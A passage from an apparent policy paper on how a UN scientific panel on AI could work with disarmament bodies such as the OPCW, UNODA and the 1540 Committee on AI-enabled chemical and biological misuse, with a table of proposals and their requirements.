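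The OPCW already has a Scientific Advisory Board, laboratories and inspectors, so it could work with the Panel without waiting for a new body. It also has more to gain, because AI models can propose unlisted poisons that its list-based inspections may miss. OPCW scientists could tell the Panel's members which predictions a competent chemist could turn into a substance, which computer scientists are poorly placed to judge. However, the CWC covers only chemicals and toxins, so a partnership with the OPCW alone would leave out contagious pathogens, which could do far more harm.

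### Proposals for connecting them

Most ways to connect these bodies require no change to resolution 79/325. The table lists who would have to agree to each proposal.

| Proposal | Who would have to agree | Change to a mandate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thematic brief on chemical and biological misuse by non-State actors | The Panel's members | None |
| UNODA official as a rapporteur or liaison officer | ODET and UNODA, with the Panel's consent | None |
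| Regular meetings between the Panel's co-chairs and treaty scientists | The Secretary-General and those he invites | None if the meetings are informal |
| Exchange of material with the science and technology report | UNODA and the Panel | None, though a sentence in India's resolution would make it regular |
| Dialogue session with speakers from UNODA and the OPCW | The Dialogue's co-chairs | None for one meeting, an Assembly decision for a permanent item |
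| Briefing for the 1540 Committee | The committee's members | None |
| Formal right for disarmament bodies to submit evidence to the Panel | The General Assembly | Amendment of resolution 79/325 |
| Permanent UN body to monitor science and security | The General Assembly, which would also have to fund it | A new mandate |

**A thematic brief** is the simplest option, because the Panel's members need no permission to issue one. A public summary of what models can do might show attackers which ones to try. The members could reduce that risk by describing types of tool and the strength of the evidence, as UNODA's staff have done, without naming the most helpful model or the step at which it helps most. Critics could also say that the International AI Safety Report already covers the subject, but a Panel brief would have the advantage of coming from members whom the Assembly appointed and who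 report to all 193 member states.

Having a UNODA official in the secretariat would make the members much less likely to overlook the subject again. Governments might object that the official would bring UNODA's interests into an independent scientific body. The Panel has already dealt with this problem for its drafting staff, who are employed by the UN's university but take instructions on content from the Panel. A UNODA official could work on the same terms.

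Some governments would probably also see a disarmament official's involvement as a sign that the Panel was moving into military affairs. Russia and India have both insisted on keeping to the agreed mandate. But one of the rapporteurs for the Preliminary Report came from the Department of Peace Operations, which deploys soldiers, and the report did not become a military study. The BWC's support unit has almost no staff time to spare, so the official would have to come from elsewhere in UNODA.

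In 2025 the United Nations' disarmament advisers recommended that the Secretary-General arrange regular meetings among the chairs of the scientific advisory bodies that serve disarmament institutions. He could invite Bengio and Ressa as guests. The Panel is not a disarmament body, so he would be reading the recommendation broadly, and a cautious government might complain. Attendance would also be uneven at first, because the OPCW has scientific advisers to send and the BWC does not. Still, the meetings would be an inexpensive way for the Panel and the disarmament bodies' scientists to find out what each group already knows.

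An **exchange with the science and technology report** could start small, with a shared draft. UNODA's staff could ask the Panel's members to check the report's paragraphs on language models, and the members could ask UNODA to check the Panel's paragraphs on weapons. India sponsors the First Committee resolution and has called for a system-wide assessment, but it also wants the Panel to keep strictly to its mandate. It might accept a sentence that lets UNODA draw on the Panel's published work and resist one that asks the Panel to write for UNODA.

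**A session at the Dialogue** would bring the subject to governments that rarely send experts to disarmament meetings, and to companies, which hold much of the relevant evidence. The Dialogue is a poor place to discuss sensitive details, but the co-chairs could limit the session to practical questions that involve no secrets, such as who should receive a company's report of an attempted misuse. Developing countries may reasonably object that, in a meeting of only two days, discussing weapons leaves less time for discussing access to AI. A session on how countries without testing institutes could get help assessing a model would address both subjects.

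**The 1540 Committee** has the strongest legal basis of the four disarmament bodies, since its resolution binds every state and covers private individuals. Panel members could explain to it how AI models differ from the materials and equipment on existing control lists, but they could not recommend which models a government should list, because their reports must not be prescriptive. The larger obstacle is that the committee may not agree even on a yearly programme of work. The Security Council has held three formal meetings on AI, in 2023, 2024 and 2025, so its members are familiar with the subject. But Bruun and colleagues report that the 2025 debate was not meant to produce a decision.

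A formal right to submit evidence would be more reliable than any of these informal arrangements, because a future co-chair with other interests could drop an informal meeting but would have to deal with a submission. Governments could add this right in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when they may reconsider the Panel's terms, but they might then reopen the whole resolution. The non-military limit became stricter during the 2025 talks, and a new negotiation could remove the room that the Panel's members found for studying non-State actors. Supporters would do better to show first, through a brief or a seconded official, that such work causes no trouble.

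A permanent monitoring body is the most ambitious idea and the hardest to justify at present. It would need new money while the UN is cutting costs, and its work would overlap with UNIDIR's Watchtower, the OPCW's scientific board and the mechanism that the BWC's parties are trying to create. Better contact between these groups and the Panel would provide much of the same benefit, and governments could judge after a few years whether anything was still missing.
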